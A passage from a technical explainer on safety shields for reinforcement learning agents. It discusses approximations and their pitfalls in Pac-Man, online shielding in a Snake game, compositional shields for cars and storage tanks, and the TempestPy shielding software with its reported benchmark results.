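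The next simplification is to look only ten steps ahead. This weakens the guarantee, because a danger eleven steps away counts as no risk, and a shield that looks too few steps ahead can be useless, as it was at the crossroads. But the guarantee for those ten steps is exact, and much of the model becomes irrelevant. If Pac-Man and a ghost each move one position per step, they can close a gap of at most 20 positions in ten steps, so the model checker can leave out any ghost farther away.

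The model checker can also solve each state's neighbourhood separately. For each of Pac-Man's decisions, it builds only the states he can reach within ten steps, computes the risks of his actions, stores those risks and deletes everything else. This gives the same risks as one large model, since nothing outside the neighbourhood can affect the next ten steps. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the model checker repeats some work, but it needs far less memory and can use several processors at once.

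### One ghost at a time

The largest saving after the removal of the dots comes from treating the ghosts separately. With 200 positions, Pac-Man and one ghost have 40,000 arrangements, so four separate ghosts require 160,000 instead of 3.2 × 10¹¹. The model checker computes the minimal risk of an action against each ghost and combines the results. For two ghosts with risks r₁ and r₂, the combined risk is

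r₁ + r₂ − r₁ × r₂.

For example, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. Jansen and colleagues justify this calculation by stating that crashes with different ghosts are independent.

The guarantee no longer holds after this step. Suppose Pac-Man can enter a tunnel with two exits, and one ghost is certain to come in from the left and another from the right. If only the first ghost came, he could escape to the right, and if only the second came, he could escape to the left, so his minimal risk against each is 0. The formula therefore gives a combined risk of 0, but he is certain to be caught, because the policy that avoids one ghost leads him into the other.

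No formula can calculate the true risk from the two separate risks alone. Both can be 0 in a deadly tunnel, and both are also 0 in a tunnel with no ghosts nearby, where the true risk is 0.

Such an error can make a δ-shield worse than no shield. Suppose Pac-Man's only alternative to the tunnel is an open path with a risk of 0.05. The tunnel has the lowest computed risk, 0, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks the open path and forces him into the tunnel. Besides the short lookahead, the separate treatment of the ghosts may help explain why the shield could not stop three or four of them from encircling Pac-Man.

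The formula can also overstate the risk. If a robot slips with probability 0.1 and then hits two obstacles at once, its risk is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.19. The highest of the separate minimal risks is a lower bound, because no policy can have a lower risk against all the ghosts than the best policy has against any one of them. To get an upper bound, the designer can fix a single route for Pac-Man, compute its risk against each ghost and add these risks. In the tunnel, either route has a total risk of 1, which is correct. In other situations this bound can be much too high, because a fixed route does not react to the ghosts.

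Even with all these reductions, the largest maze required 269,426 model-checking runs. On one processor core, they took 19,941 seconds in total, or about 0.07 seconds per run. The total is about five and a half hours, which Jansen and colleagues round up to six.

### Checking the next decision on the way there

All this computation happens before the agent starts, and much of it concerns states the agent may never visit. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute the risks while the agent is moving. Their method suits agents that make decisions only now and then, such as a robot that drives down a corridor and chooses a new direction at the next crossing.

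When the robot enters the corridor, the shield starts to build a small model of what could happen next. In this model, only the other agents make decisions until the robot reaches the crossing, and they choose at random with known probabilities. The model then continues for h more steps, in which the robot also makes decisions. The model checker computes the minimal risk for each direction at the crossing, and the shield applies the δ-rule when the robot arrives.

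Each of these risks is an average over the places where the other agents might be by then, which can be misleading. Suppose another robot will be in the left corridor with probability 0.1. Turning left is certain to cause a collision if the robot is there and is harmless otherwise, while turning right has a risk of 0.2 in either case. The average risk of turning left is 0.1, so a shield with δ = 1 permits only a left turn, even if the other robot turns out to be in the left corridor.

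Könighofer and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the risks whenever another agent makes a decision, if there is enough time. The update takes little computation because the new situation is already a state in the old model, so the shield can reuse the earlier results.

They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat five apples before the other does and loses if it collides. They timed 200 shield computations on a laptop-class processor:

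| Lookahead h | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | less than 1 s | less than 1 s |
| 20 steps | less than 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 steps | more than 10 s | minutes |

Computation time grows exponentially with the lookahead but is nearly the same for snakes 10 and 15 units long. With a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost by colliding during training. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for the unshielded snake. In most of the group's later experiments with neural networks, however, snakes trained with a shield collided more often after it was removed than snakes trained without one.

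Könighofer and colleagues contrast their timings with the six hours it took to compute Pac-Man's shield. The comparison is rough, because Snake has one opponent instead of four and its shield computes risks only for the decisions that come up. Another opponent would enlarge each of the small models.

If a computation finishes before the agent arrives, its guarantee covers the lookahead, subject to the averaging problem. Nothing ensures that it will finish in time, so the agent needs a safe fallback. Stopping to wait is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a motorway.

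### A separate shield for each agent

When a designer controls all the agents, each can have its own small shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this approach to a line of cars. The front car drives at random, and each of the others chooses whether to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

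If speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second in steps of 2, and gaps are measured in whole metres, one car and the car in front of it have about 51,000 states. Three cars have about 165 million, and ten have about 6 × 10³².

A shield that monitors only the gap in front cannot work for a car in the middle, because if the car behind runs into it, both stop and it can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each shield can rely on guarantees from other shields. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee without any assumptions that it will never hit the car in front. The next shield relies on this guarantee and provides the same one to the car ahead of it, and so on up the line. Each guarantee depends only on earlier ones, so all of them hold. The cars don't have to communicate while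 driving.

| Shield | Largest gap | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| One shield for three cars | 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% done |
| One shield for three cars | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| Separate shields | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| Separate shields | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

The cars all follow the same rules, so a shield for one car can be copied to all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten connected storage tanks, computing the shields took less than a second. A tank in the plant can be guaranteed not to run dry only if the tanks that supply it have the same guarantee.

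The guarantee holds in full because these are classical shields, which rule out every violation. With a positive risk limit, the promises would be less reliable. If each of the nine cars' promises failed with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one failed could be as high as 0.45.

Separate shields can be less permissive than a shared one because each has to account for anything the other agents might do within their promises. The designer also has to find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

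Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the loss of permissiveness with two agents. Suppose two robots may use a bridge, but not at the same time. Without promises, each shield must keep its robot off the bridge, because the other robot might be on it. If the second robot promises to stay off, the first can cross.

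Adalat and colleagues search for such promises automatically and check all the agents' promises together, so two agents can rely on each other without a fixed order. A learning algorithm then tries out the sets of promises that passed the check, switching between them only at the start of an episode. In three of their six test environments, the requirement allowed no independent shields. Where such shields existed, promises led to higher rewards than independent shields did, close to those of agents with a single central shield.

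This check is still subject to state explosion because it uses the combined states of all the agents and an automaton for each promise. Its model can be even larger than the one for a central shield. The agents act separately afterwards, but the computation beforehand is still centralised. The method of Brorholt and colleagues saves much more computation if someone can put the promises in order.

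### Software for building shields

Researchers who train agents have rarely used shields, partly because the tools were hard to combine. Tempest runs from the command line and writes the risks to a file, while most learning software uses Python. The 2026 paper *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Tempest's developers, introduces TempestPy, which connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments.

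The user gives TempestPy a model in PRISM's language, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and the highest acceptable risk for an action. TempestPy computes all the risks once, before training, and then works as a pre-shield or a post-shield. The threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk can exceed it, as with other limits on single actions.

The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake in this function would make the shield look up the risks of the wrong state, and the computed guarantee would no longer apply.

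*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* makes modelling easier by adding MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with automatically generated PRISM models that need no translation function. The grid worlds can contain slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat themselves, and other moving characters. The model treats these characters as opponents who always make the worst possible move for the agent. Tempest can now compute reliable error bounds for such games as well as for MDPs.

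The paper tests the software in two of these worlds, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent has to pass lava on tiles where it slips north or south with probability 0.1. With shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in. In the second world, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

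These experiments measure how well the agents learn rather than how large a model the software can handle. Tempest still stores every state individually when it computes a shield, which limits it to small models. Its developers plan to add decision diagrams or similar methods, which Storm already uses for ordinary model checking.
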